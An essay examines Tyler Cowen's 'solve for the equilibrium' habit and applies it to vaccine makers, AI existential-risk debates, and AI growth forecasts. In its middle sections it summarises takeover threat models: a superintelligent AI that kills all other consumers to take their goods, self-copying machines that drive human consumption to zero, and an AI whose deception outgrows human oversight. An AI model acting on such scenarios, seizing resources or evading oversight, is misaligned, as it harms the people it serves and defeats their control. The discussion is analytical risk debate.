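# Tyler Cowen's "solve for the equilibrium" and arguments about AI risk

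## What "solve for the equilibrium" asks a reader to do

"Solve for the equilibrium" is an instruction that Tyler Cowen, an American economist at George Mason University, repeats on his blog, Marginal Revolution. It means working out how everyone affected by an event or policy will respond, and where those responses will settle, before judging it. Cowen says in *Welcome to Tyler Cowen's Web Page* that he writes for the blog daily. His co-author there, the economist Alex Tabarrok, also uses the phrase.

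In writing about artificial intelligence, Cowen has applied the same habit of thought to predictions that AI will wipe out humanity, forecasts of economic growth, and calls to halt development. He often does this without using the phrase, which is missing, for example, from his March 2023 essay on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Because he mostly uses the catchphrase for other topics, this section treats the method separately from it.

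### Equilibrium and response

Economists use "equilibrium" in several senses, which often causes confusion that Noah Smith tried to clear up in Noahpinion's *What is an economic equilibrium?* (2013). Here it means a state in which no one has reason to change what they are doing, given what the others are doing. Game theorists have a stricter version, the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the others' choices. A contributor to Econlib, an economics website, holds that all of economics comes down to optimization and equilibrium. In this account, people and firms pursue their aims within their means, and equilibrium is where their competing efforts "form a stable arrangement".

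Strategic responses move a situation from one equilibrium to another. A strategic response is a change in behaviour that someone makes because of what others did or what they expect others to do. A first-order effect, by contrast, is the direct result of an action before anyone adjusts to it.

A change's first-order effect and its equilibrium effect can point in opposite directions. *Unit 2 Technology and incentives*, part of an economics textbook from CORE Econ, gives an example from the theory of Thomas Malthus. When someone invents a better way to farm, the first-order effect is that incomes rise above subsistence. But in Malthus's theory, population grows whenever incomes are above subsistence, and a larger population means less output per person. Incomes therefore fall until, in the new equilibrium, there are more people who are as poor as before. Someone who considered only the first-order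 effect would conclude that the invention had made people richer.

Cowen has never published the method as a procedure, as far as his posts show, but it comes to something like this:

1. Name the actors whom the change touches.
2. Say what each of them wants and is able to do.
3. Let each respond to the change.
4. Let the others respond to those responses.
5. Stop when no one would move again.

Most of the difficulty lies in the first two lines. A father writing on Marginal Revolution describes offering his children, aged 9 and 12, a prisoner's dilemma for cash. Each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. The textbook solution is that both cheat. The children kept cooperating because the money came from their father, who had forgotten to count himself as a player. When he raised the reward for cheating, one child cheated,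 the other cooperated, and they split the winnings, a move he had not allowed for.

The last step can also go wrong, because there may be more than one equilibrium. Cowen's summary of the Diamond-Dybvig model of banking, on Marginal Revolution, describes two. If depositors expect others to leave their money in the bank, they leave theirs in too, and there is no run. If they expect a run, each tries to withdraw early, the bank has to sell its loans at a bad price, and the run happens because people expected it. The five steps give a reader no way to predict which equilibrium will occur.

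The reader also has to decide how many markets to consider. In partial equilibrium analysis, an economist studies one market and holds the rest fixed, while in general equilibrium analysis all markets adjust together. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond warns that calculating a general equilibrium is "by no means straightforward" and depends on assumptions. A blog reader who has five minutes to think about a news story will do a partial analysis, and will have to guess which effects outside that market are small enough to ignore.

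### The vaccine makers

*The vaccine makers have solved for the equilibrium*, a Marginal Revolution post from January 2020, illustrates the steps, though Cowen left nearly all of the reasoning to his readers. The post consists of its title and a long quotation from the health reporter Helen Branswell. She reported that GSK still wanted to help in public health emergencies but could not keep doing so in the old way. Sanofi Pasteur felt that its Zika vaccine work had only damaged its reputation. Merck would finish its Ebola vaccine but would not start on other strains of Ebola or on the related Marburg virus. Richard Hatchett, head of CEPI, which funds early work on vaccines for emerging diseases, summed up the companies' view of emergency demands as "completely unsustainable".

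The actors are the companies and the governments and health agencies that call on them. The agencies want a vaccine quickly once an outbreak starts but are reluctant to pay for one between outbreaks. The companies want a return on their investment and a good reputation. The first-order effect of an emergency demand is that companies put other projects aside and start work, as the agency hoped.

*Developing Vaccines for SARS-CoV-2 and Future Epidemics and Pandemics* (Billington, Deschamps and colleagues, 2020) describes the less welcome consequences from the companies' side. A typical vaccine programme can cost more than a billion dollars and take over a decade, with an average failure rate of 94%. In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, several firms rushed candidates into trials, but the epidemic began to wane before most could finish mid-stage tests. The World Health Organization declared Zika an emergency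 in February 2016, and the emergency was over by November. Public money covered only a fraction of the direct costs and almost none of the cost of delaying other products, and it tended to stop when the emergency ended.

A company that has been through this a few times expects the next demand to go the same way, so its best response is to make itself unavailable. The equilibrium in Cowen's title is therefore that each demand agencies make on these terms leaves them with fewer firms to call on next time.

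There is some reason to be cautious about this evidence, because Billington and the other authors worked for GSK, Sanofi, Merck, Janssen and Novavax, and a company that talks publicly about leaving may simply be bargaining for better terms. But at least one company did leave. Endpoints News' *GlaxoSmithKline drops out of Ebola vaccine development* reports that GSK gave its experimental Ebola and Marburg vaccines to the non-profit Sabin Vaccine Institute for free.

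The reader then asks whether anyone would move again. The agencies have the most to lose if no company is ready to make emergency vaccines, so they would move next. Branswell's article was two years old when Cowen quoted it. In January 2018, CIDRAP's *Drug companies wary of repeated calls for emergency vaccines* had already reported that GSK would dedicate a plant to emergency vaccines if someone paid for it, but no one had committed the money.

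On 14 April 2020, less than three months after Cowen's post, GSK announced that it was joining Sanofi to develop a Covid-19 vaccine. Sanofi's part of the work already had American public funding. Fortune (2020) counted dozens of companies trying to develop one. The title was therefore wrong as a forecast of the next emergency, most likely because the payoffs had changed. Covid-19 was spreading in rich countries that were ready to spend heavily, and no one could expect demand to vanish in nine months.

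The old terms returned once the emergency faded. Marginal Revolution's *The equilibrium* (2022) quotes a report from that April on idle vaccine makers. Aspen Pharmacare of South Africa had prepared to bottle the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for Africa but had received no orders. The Serum Institute of India had stopped making Covid shots with 200 million doses in stock. So the solution held for companies facing the old terms, which Covid had suspended for a couple of years.

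### How Cowen uses the phrase

The earliest use found on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, is in the 2008 post *Another way to limit draws in chess*, though an older one may exist. Cowen quotes the grandmaster John Nunn's idea that a draw offer should stay open for ten moves, so that the opponent can try something daring and still claim the draw if it fails. He wonders about a similar rule that would make currency traders keep any offer open for a week, and ends with "Solve for the resulting equilibrium, and see how it matters." The exact phrase "solve for the equilibrium" appears by about late 2010, in a post on a French law that forbade discounts on e-books. This time he offers an answer of sorts, putting the equilibrium price of a bestseller below $10.

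Cowen usually leaves the answer to the reader. The typical post is just a quoted news item under the title "Solve for the equilibrium". Examples include a gang blocking Haiti's largest fuel terminal and the Seattle City Council considering making poverty a defence for most minor crimes. Sometimes Cowen doesn't know the answer either. When a Virginia county began giving third doses of Covid vaccine without asking for proof of medical need, he wrote on Marginal Revolution that he was "genuinely unsure" how it would play out.

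Other posts list possible answers. When the American trial of AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine was still halted but the British one had resumed, Cowen noticed that public health experts were criticizing neither decision. He offered seven explanations and ended the post by asking readers, "Your choice?" One explanation was that the experts' incentives lead them to voice mostly cautious opinions. Another was that they were quietly happy for America to free-ride on British data.

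Cowen also credits other people with solving for the equilibrium. In one Marginal Revolution post, he credits the foreign policy writer Robert Kagan, who argued that if American presidents could accept foreign help in digging up dirt on their rivals, every government would have an incentive to look for it. Cowen mostly agreed, but wondered whether foreign governments had been doing this for years and keeping what they found. If so, Kagan's equilibrium had partly arrived already. In another post, he credits passengers from the cruise ship Grand Princess, who were quarantined on an air force base early in the pandemic. Officials had promised to test them all, but a positive result would have kept them there longer, and 568 of 858 declined.

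Full solutions are rarer than the one-liners and tend to be more interesting. On Marginal Revolution, Cowen worked out in eight points what friendship would be like if people could partly read each other's minds. For example, some would think all their worst thoughts at a first meeting, so that later bad thoughts would reveal nothing new. He also explained there why people gave up social distancing so soon. Distanced goods such as food delivery were getting more expensive, and a year without bars was harder to make up for afterwards than two months. Most importantly, people who would not accept a small risk of death for a restaurant meal would accept it to live like everyone around them.

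The blog's search returns about 219 results for the words, but some are loose matches, such as a birthday note for the economist Gerard Debreu, so it is hard to say how often Cowen has used the phrase.

He has not explained it at any length either. The closest he has come is a remark in a 2020 list of links, about an article with ten arguments against immunity passports. Cowen complained that it did not solve for the equilibrium without passports and compare the two "in terms of cost, unfairness, and the like". A reader therefore has to go through the five steps twice, once with the policy and once without it, because people also respond when there is no policy. Elsewhere he places a piece of such reasoning in the tradition of Thomas Schelling, the economist who studied threats and deterrence.

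The Waiter's Pad's *What's next to a cash register?* treats "solve for the equilibrium" as shorthand for "and then what?" and quotes Cowen on regulating Facebook. He said heavy regulation would look good in the short run because people would have trouble finding the bad material, but over the medium term other websites would spring up to carry whatever Facebook had banned.

Cowen also uses the phrase casually about AI, with no thought of catastrophe. In a column on the future of the internet, he guessed that people would soon get their news and their friends' updates through an AI that gathered them from other services, and that writers would have to learn to promote themselves to it. On the blog he added, "Solve for the whole equilibrium!", explaining that many more institutions are aggregators than one might think. After the release of GPT-4, he argued that language models were so useful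 that Chinese users would seek out the best ones, which China would not be censoring, and told readers to solve for the political equilibrium.

### "Cult of equilibrium"

The forum post *Cult of equilibrium* complains that people repeat "solve for the equilibrium" like a mantra, and suspects that it is often a fancy way of telling someone to consider the consequences. Its main argument is that solving for the equilibrium assumes one action or rule, followed by no further interference until the system settles. In almost all the situations people deal with, they look at the early results and make corrections long before that.

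The post's best example is a steel tool, which at chemical equilibrium is a pile of rust. That is no reason to do without steel tools. Modern fighter planes are unstable in the air by design, which lets them turn in ways a stable plane cannot, and a computer corrects their flight thousands of times a second. On this view, such systems are fine as long as people know they are unstable, have a way to correct them, and keep that correction going.

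The other complaint is that stable does not mean good. In the prisoner's dilemma the Nash equilibrium is for both players to cheat, which the post calls the worst result for everyone. (Strictly, a player who cooperates with a cheat does worse still. But both would be better off if both cooperated.)

That second complaint is true, but it does little to weaken the case for solving for the equilibrium. The Richmond Fed also grants that an equilibrium can be less than optimal for society, and Cowen's vaccine post predicts trouble without endorsing it. The complaint does apply to anyone who argues that things should be left alone because we know where they will settle.

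The point about corrections has a better answer than the one in the post. The people who make corrections are also actors with their own goals and resources, so a correction that others can foresee is one more response to include. Cowen included such responses when Han Kuo-yu, a populist who favoured closer ties with China, was running for president of Taiwan. His list of what might happen if Han won and called for reunification includes a rival candidate who splits the vote, a president who suspends the election, and an army that deposes Han. In the last outcome on the list, Han foresees all this and never calls for reunification, so the corrections work without anyone having to carry them out.

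The analysis of the steel tool should also include its owner. A well-oiled tool is an equilibrium as long as the owner thinks the oil is worth buying. The five steps are meant for questions like whether someone will keep paying for upkeep. In the case of emergency vaccines, everyone could see that a standby plant would fix the problem, but in early 2018 nobody would pay for one.

Part of the objection still holds. No one can include a correction that no one foresees, and a reader who worked through the vaccine case in 2018 could not have accounted for Covid. People also take time to find their best replies. A guest writer on Marginal Revolution made this point about poker. The best players come close to the strategies that game theorists recommend, but they get there through trial and error and rules that earlier players tested, and rarely by solving for them. An equilibrium that people reach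 this way may be years away, and the five steps don't include a way to estimate how long it will take.

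## Cowen's case against predictions of AI doom

Cowen argued in a March 2023 Marginal Revolution essay, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, that with AI no one can foresee much beyond the short term, so predictions of human extinction deserve little weight. The Free Press, an online news outlet, reprinted the essay that May, and its editor called it the best she had read on the subject.

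### Radical agnosticism

Cowen begins by noting that most living Americans have lived through neither a collapse of their country's dominance nor a radical new technology. He argues that AI will be such a technology and that hardly anyone is ready for it. He dismisses nearly all the reactions he sees, from both optimists and pessimists, as ways of coping.

Cowen's main precedent is the printing press. It enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions, but he also connects it with the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. No one in Gutenberg's day had any real idea of what was coming, nor did anyone at the start of the fossil fuel era. People can imperfectly predict the near-term results of a radical technology, but Cowen thinks no one is good at predicting even the medium term. Even so, he believes anyone replaying history would choose to have the press.

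He infers from this that any specific prediction about where AI will lead is unlikely to come true, including the prediction that it will kill everyone. He calls extinction "a distant possibility, just like every other future".

Cowen also has a theory of why intelligent people talk themselves into expecting doom. He argues that destruction is easier than creation, and also easier to describe. A person who predicts the end need only say "boom!", while explaining how a society with powerful AI would hold together requires describing how a great many people would adjust to one another, which no one can do in detail. So the longer people argue from a blank slate, the more pessimistic they get. At some point, Cowen writes, one's "inner Hayekian" has to step in, a reference to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who stressed how little of a society's knowledge any one mind can hold. He concludes that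 the right response to a prediction of doom is "radical agnosticism", and that it is a mistake to argue on the predictor's terms.

The theory about pessimism is plausible, but it is about how people come to believe something, so it isn't evidence about what AI will do. It is a reason to be less impressed when someone becomes convinced of doom after a year of online argument.

Despite his agnosticism, Cowen does not recommend waiting, because he thinks the old stability is ending anyway and doubts that China would wait. He supports work on alignment, meaning efforts to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

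Cowen does not solve for an equilibrium in the essay. Apart from a brief mention of China, he names no actors with their own aims and options, and he does not trace a chain of responses until it settles. If he is right that no one is good at predicting the medium-term effects of radical new technology, it is hard to see how anyone could solve for an equilibrium here.

The essay can be read as consistent with the catchphrase. Solving for the equilibrium requires actors whose aims a reader can work out, such as GSK and the World Health Organization. If AI becomes far more advanced than it is today, the actors may include the AI systems themselves, and no one knows what they would be trying to achieve. On this reading, Cowen still believes in the method but declines to use it when the actors' aims are unknown.

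But Cowen doesn't consistently decline to make predictions. In the same essay, he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad "considerably" and thinks AI might prolong American dominance and help with other existential risks. Those are medium-term forecasts about a radical technology. After GPT-4 came out, he also told readers to solve for the political equilibrium in China. An agnostic who makes such forecasts needs a reason to treat forecasts of disaster differently, and the remark about "boom!" is most of the reason he gives.

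### Three replies

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He gives the example of astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. No one could say what would happen next, but that uncertainty wouldn't reassure anyone.

Alexander tries several ways of finding a sound argument in the essay. Perhaps Cowen means that humanity has survived every major invention since agriculture, so the starting estimate of the risk should be close to zero. Alexander replies that one could instead count the dozen or so times when a more intelligent species of hominid arose and, on his telling, wiped out its predecessor, which would put the estimate close to 100%. Cowen gives no reason to prefer the first count. Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction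 is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. The aliens might also want to buy uranium, make converts or settle Venus, but thinking up more possibilities doesn't make their ship any safer. Alexander also considers the rule that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it, and recalls doctors who applied that rule early in the pandemic when judging whether the coronavirus could spread between people.

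He put his own estimate of extinction at 33% and asked for Cowen's, which the essay does not give.

Alexander's charge fits the sentence in which Cowen treats extinction like every other distant future, but it fits the essay as a whole less well. Cowen argues from "no one knows" to "take the plunge" by claiming that the stable past is no longer available, so refusing AI also means facing an unknown future. Alexander skips that step, and his starship analogy has no counterpart to it, because nobody is choosing whether the ship should come. Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is also questionable. He would give a 50% chance to any statement he knew nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". But that figure depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which is the same fault he finds in counting starship stories. If bloxors might be greeblic or any of nine other things, 10% seems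 just as natural.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz focused on Cowen's claim that all specific scenarios are unlikely. He agrees with Cowen about almost every other technology and accepts that the details are hard to foresee, but he thinks the bad outcome doesn't depend on them. If people build something that is smarter and faster than they are, can copy itself and has a goal to pursue, he argues, control of the future will pass to it by default, whoever builds it and however the handover happens. Most of the ways it could then arrange the world would contain nothing that people value. He thinks the world suits humans as well as it does because human intelligence has shaped it with no serious rival. He cites the version of the Prometheus myth he learned, in which the Greek gods kept fire from humans for fear that humans would displace them. The gods could have been right about that without foreseeing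 particular inventions such as the steam engine.

Mowshowitz's argument comes closer to solving for an equilibrium than anything in Cowen's essay. He names an actor, says what it could do, and claims that many different paths lead to the same outcome. Like other arguments of this kind, it could fail if he is wrong about what the AI would aim at, or if a government or a rival AI responds along the way and changes the outcome. Mowshowitz thinks such a response would be extremely hard to carry out, though he doesn't rule it out.

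Cowen's reaction to both critics comes second-hand from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. Among other things, Cowen complained that they had not applied historical analysis or addressed the argument about China. Alexander does ignore China, but Mowshowitz answered the essay passage by passage, covering both history and China, so the complaint seems unfair to him.

Aschenbrenner had debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference and tried to give him the history he wanted. During the early Cold War, false alarms nearly set off nuclear launches. People could want reliable command and control over the missiles without predicting a particular accident, and Aschenbrenner wants the same for AI, which he expects to be a more powerful weapon. Like Cowen, he puts little weight on any single scenario. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 5% over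 20 years, which he considered optimistic but still frightening.

Aschenbrenner also criticized Cowen's record on AI. About a year before the essay, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky had suggested that AI with general, human-level abilities might arrive soon. Cowen answered that such forecasts made his head hurt and, in Aschenbrenner's paraphrase, that no one could predict such a thing. AI then progressed quickly, and Cowen changed his mind. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and others who built the language model GPT-3 had predicted this progress. They later left its maker, OpenAI, to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was doing too little about safety. Aschenbrenner saw the same error in Cowen's later claim that no one could foresee existential risk.

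That is a fair criticism of Cowen's confidence about what is unpredictable, but it shows less than Aschenbrenner suggests. Kaplan and his co-authors had measured how language models improve as they grow, so they had a trend to extrapolate, and nobody has a similar trend for extinction. It is also easier to forecast what a technology will be able to do than how it will affect a society. For example, a printer in 1450 might well have predicted cheap books without foreseeing the Reformation.

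### "Show us your models"

In May 2023 Cowen appeared on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. According to the episode description, which Cowen (2023) quoted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argues that people who expect AI to destroy mankind "need to make a more convincing case". The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him on what would count as a convincing case. He said that for Covid and climate change, anyone can look up a model, decide whether they like its assumptions, and check it against data. He had asked well-informed people about extinction by AI and found that in about 20 years of discussion "there isn't a single model done".

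One commenter replied with a story in which someone ten million years ago claims that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths, and is asked for a model to test against data. The animals live on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee in a fight, and there is no trend of chimpanzees killing more sloths each century, so the forecaster has to speculate about weapons that don't exist yet.

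The story shows that a true warning can fail Cowen's test, so failing it is no evidence of safety. But the story doesn't help tell true warnings from false ones. For every speculative story that came true, there must be many that didn't, and all of those would have failed the test in the same way.

Another commenter took the request more literally and offered $300 for a model of how much capability an AI gains from each round of improving itself. Growth accelerates in some feedback loops, as in the computer game Factorio, where mining machines supply the material for more mining machines until they cover every patch of ore. Other loops soon level off, as when a compiler, a program that turns code into a runnable program, produces a faster version of itself and then has little left to improve. The commenter also proposed testing the model against data, which Cowen might have liked, by checking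 whether it implies that a self-improving AI should have killed everyone in 1982.

*Tyler Cowen's challenge* also appeared on the EA Forum, where one commenter mentioned a model by Joe Carlsmith, in which doom requires a series of conditions all to hold, but doubted that Cowen would like it. Another called any mathematical modelling at this stage "pretense of knowledge", Hayek's phrase. That objection is awkward for Cowen, because if no one can foresee the medium term, then no model of it deserves much trust, and the critics who decline to build one are following his essay's own reasoning. A third commenter did build a model, in which alignment improves at first and then collapses once the AI's skill at deception outgrows human oversight. By this commenter's account, Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence.

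### An AI that can take everything

*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a forum post written in answer to Cowen's challenge, starts from a textbook economy in which people trade but produce nothing. Each consumer owns some of every good, always wants more of each, and takes prices as given. At Walrasian equilibrium prices, everyone buys the best bundle they can afford, and demand for each good matches the supply.

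The author then makes one consumer a superintelligent AI. Before trading starts, the AI can kill all the other consumers and take their goods, at no cost and with no chance of failure. A "Walrasian Existential Risk" equilibrium adds to the textbook version the requirement that the AI choose whichever option gives it more utility, killing them or not.

There is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone, and no other equilibrium gives it higher utility, because an AI that has taken everything cannot do better by trading for part of it. The author notes that another equilibrium could give the AI equal utility if it would have got everything it wanted anyway. The stated assumptions rule this out, since the other consumers would spend their wealth on themselves and the AI would always want what they had bought. Equal utility would require an AI whose wants can be fully satisfied. The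 author is hopeful about building one but worries that less modest systems would outcompete it.

The author concedes that adding the option to kill feels "almost like cheating". The aim is to make sceptics say which assumption they reject. They may doubt that an AI could ever kill everyone, or expect other AIs to keep it in check, though the author expects the AIs to split the spoils. They may expect its makers to give it safer goals. Or they may say that language models don't pursue goals in this sense. That objection has weakened as companies have turned to building agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

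A commenter questioned a different assumption, that nothing is produced. If people can make some things at a lower cost than the AI can, killing them means losing everything they would have made, and the AI may be better off trading with them. This is a real gap in the model, but trade would protect people only as long as their work was worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use.

### Machines that make machines

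*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes an economy in which AI produces more AI until human consumption falls to zero, without anyone having to kill anyone. The chapter is a survey, and the result comes from *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), which derives it only under certain conditions.

Firms in their model combine machines with electricity, which is in fixed supply, to produce either goods for people or new machines. The economy has to replace the machines it uses. People decide how much electricity each machine gets and can unplug it. The machine's software determines how to split the output, and every new machine carries a copy of that software. An ideal machine makes exactly one replacement for itself and turns the rest of its output into goods. Problems begin when a copying error creates a machine that makes slightly more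 than one replacement.

A made-up example shows where this can lead. Suppose that H machines, sharing all the electricity, produce 4H/(H + 1) units of output, and that replacing each machine takes 1 unit. One machine produces 2 units. Replacing it leaves people 1 unit to consume, the most they can get with any number of machines. Three machines produce 3 units, which is 50% more, but replacing them takes all 3 and leaves people nothing to consume.

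Whether the economy slides from the first state to the second depends on what buyers know about the machines:

| What buyers can see | Stable equilibrium |
|---|---|
| The software, perfectly | Can be the efficient one |
| Nothing | Only the one with zero human consumption |
| A noisy signal of how many copies a machine makes | Only the one with zero human consumption, however precise the signal |

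With perfect information, the price of over-copying machines can drop to zero. Firms then have no reason to give these machines the electricity to multiply, and the machines die out. With no information, over-copying machines get as much electricity as the others and multiply faster.

Surprisingly, Ely and Szentes find that a very good signal, unlike a perfect one, fails against very small errors (last row of the table). A machine that makes 1 + ε copies of itself gains on the others in proportion to ε. As ε shrinks, the machine becomes harder to tell from an ideal one, and the penalty that market prices can impose shrinks faster than ε does. Below some value of ε, the penalty is always too small to offset the machine's gain. Small advantages also compound. At 1.01 copies per round, one stray machine has about 145 descendants after 500 rounds, while an ideal machine still has one.

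Economists usually expect competitive markets like this one to reach an efficient result, but here the only stable result is that people starve. The model leaves out collective action, which matters because people own all the electricity and could cut the machines off if they acted together. Each person acts alone because the model has no government. Hadfield and Koh discuss government measures such as registering AI agents, recording their behaviour and licensing them. Records alone would be just another noisy signal, so prices that reflected them would not preserve the efficient equilibrium. A licensing authority that could shut machines down is outside the model. Hadfield and Koh regard the kind of economy people end up with as "a design choice".

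Cowen had posted an earlier draft of the paper in October 2023. In Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he wrote that "we finally have a model of some of these claims", whether or not one agreed with it, and suggested changes. One was to let costs rise with scale, which would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying. The model already does this to some extent, because electricity is fixed and each extra machine adds less output than the last. In the example, the number of machines stops growing at three, but people have already lost everything by then.

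He also wanted richer contracts between humans and machines, because he read the draft as giving humans only one strategy, to "destroy the mutant machine, if detected". Richer contracts would help if machines cared about what they were offered, but the model represents a machine only by the number of copies it makes, so humans have nothing to offer it. His other idea, that rogue machines might grow at the expense of other machines instead of people, is harder to judge without working it out.

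Ely and Szentes's paper gave Cowen assumptions to argue about but no data to test them with. His post about it seems to be the closest he has come to equilibrium reasoning about doom, though it doesn't use the phrase "solve for the equilibrium." No post from 2024 to 2026 has been found in which he uses the phrase against predictions of doom.

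## Growth forecasts and the test of market prices

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), Cowen predicts that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. Some forecasters think growth of 30% a year is possible. Cowen's post doesn't contain the phrase "solve for the equilibrium", but it is much closer to the method than his essay on existential risk is, because it follows how people and industries adjust once AI arrives.

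### Why Cowen expects a slow take-off

Cowen starts with the Baumol-Bowen cost disease, the tendency of less productive industries to take up a growing share of the economy. For example, in a made-up economy of 100 workers, people always want one lesson with every manufactured good. A worker can produce one good or one lesson, so 50 people work in factories and 50 teach. Then machines double what each factory worker can make. Nobody wants the extra goods without extra lessons, so workers leave the factories to teach until the numbers of goods and lessons match again.

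| Goods per factory worker | Workers who teach | Goods produced (and lessons) | Gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | – |
| 2 | 67 | 67 | 33% |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| 8 | 89 | 89 | 11% |

This economy can never produce more than 100 of each, however good the machines get. Cowen thinks much of the American economy is like the teachers, because it consists of inefficient sectors, often run or subsidized by government, that will be slow to use AI well. He told someone who works in AI that sitting in on a Faculty Senate meeting would be enough to convince them of this.

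He next argues that human bottlenecks matter more as AI gets better. If AI produced good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, the supply of new medicines would still depend on how quickly the Food and Drug Administration approved them. Energy shortages and employees who hate AI could also limit its benefits. Cowen draws on the O-ring model, in which the worst performer limits everyone's results, as when a basketball team's weakest defender keeps leaving an opponent open. Once humans are the weakest members of a team, he argues, making the AI smarter does little for the team. In Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he writes that the stronger the AI, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you".

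History also makes Cowen cautious. Electricity arguably took up to 40 years to spread, and American growth has stayed near 2% a year through enormous changes in technology. He admits he cannot fully explain why, and calls the half-point figure "very much a guess".

Cowen's argument doesn't depend on doubts about the technology, so better AI models are not evidence against his forecast. He gave the same number in 2026, after more than a year of rapid progress. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* that Cowen told an AI conference that 40% to 50% of American GDP would be "very slow to adjust" and that growth would rise from 2% to 2.5%. Cowen thinks this would be enough to make the national debt manageable. It would also make the economy about 16% larger after 30 years than it would otherwise have been, a large gain but one that would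 hardly transform society.

Cowen's argument is weak because he doesn't check whether people would respond to the bottlenecks he describes. If only slow approval keeps a company from selling a valuable drug, the company has more reason to lobby for faster approval or to launch abroad. Students with a good AI tutor have less reason to pay for a university that hasn't changed. The more a bottleneck holds back, the more someone gains by getting around it. Cowen may be right that these changes will take decades, but his half-point forecast depends on how many decades, and his post gives no way to estimate that.

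People can also easily go wrong when they trace responses in words. In February 2026, a widely read essay by Citrini described a scenario in which companies replace office workers with AI, the workers cut their spending, and the companies respond with still more AI, until output keeps growing while wages almost vanish. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin objects that income has to go somewhere, so somebody must be buying what the companies produce. He doubts that anyone, except perhaps Milton Friedman, can work out a general equilibrium in their head.

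### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones has used equations to study how AI could affect growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) agrees with Cowen that bottlenecks, which he calls weak links, limit growth. He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, for example, but a person still has to decide which one. Jones nevertheless thinks growth could well accelerate once machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

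Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, puts software at about 2% of the American economy. Even free and unlimited software would therefore make only a modest difference. The post also cites one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which cognitive labour accounts for half of all inputs and replacing all of it with AI raises GDP by just 19% over a few decades.

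In the made-up economy, each doubling of what machines can do helps less than the one before until machines learn to teach. After that, each doubling also doubles the output of both goods and lessons. Jones and Tonetti (2026) model automation spreading in this way through the production of both goods and ideas. They find that machines' productivity has historically grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers doing the same tasks, so productivity at a task grows faster once machines take it over.

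The timing of the acceleration depends heavily on the assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a critical blog post, cites Jones and Tonetti's estimate that output will be 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. But Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger himself expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Jones and Tonetti warn that their draft's numbers may change. All these writers accept that bottlenecks slow growth, but they differ over how long the bottlenecks will last.

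Jones adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. Cowen's post leaves this point out. A forecast of slow growth does not imply low risk, because someone who used AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab would not have to wait for universities and hospitals to modernize.

Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists Cowen among the signatories of "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement on AI and the economy that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) released in July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Top economists and AI leaders warn of ‘unprecedented transformation’* quotes its prediction that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". According to Newsday, the statement adds that the result could be a transformation "larger than the Industrial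 Revolution" in a far shorter time. That is hard to reconcile with growth of 2.5%, unless "may" and "could" are read as describing only a possibility. Cowen can expect 2.5% and still see some chance of far more, but then the half-point estimate describes only the future he thinks most likely.

### The investment challenge

Cowen's 2025 post also appeals to financial markets. He writes that traders know about AI and that current prices don't reflect an expectation of very rapid transformation. By September 2026 he had turned this argument into a challenge, asking people who worry about AI to name investments that follow from their view. He had earlier asked for a mathematical model of doom.

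Yglesias (2026), a political writer, answers in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI is mostly to buy. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off, and to get a job at Anthropic for the stock, which he didn't do but which would also have paid off. Some recommend options that pay only if the whole stock market rises sharply. He explains that worried people believe AI will advance at a transformative pace and that this might lead to human extinction. The second belief drives their policy proposals, but the first matters more to prices. For an investor, he argues, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He does find it "a little embarrassing" that their view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

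There is less to be embarrassed about than he suggests. Suppose an investor sees an 85% chance of extinction within 20 years and expects chip shares to beat bonds if humanity survives. Neither asset is worth anything to her if everyone dies, so she considers only the futures where she lives and buys the shares. She would do the same if she put the risk at 5%. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, prove a general version of this. When two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on beliefs about the futures in which money still has a use.

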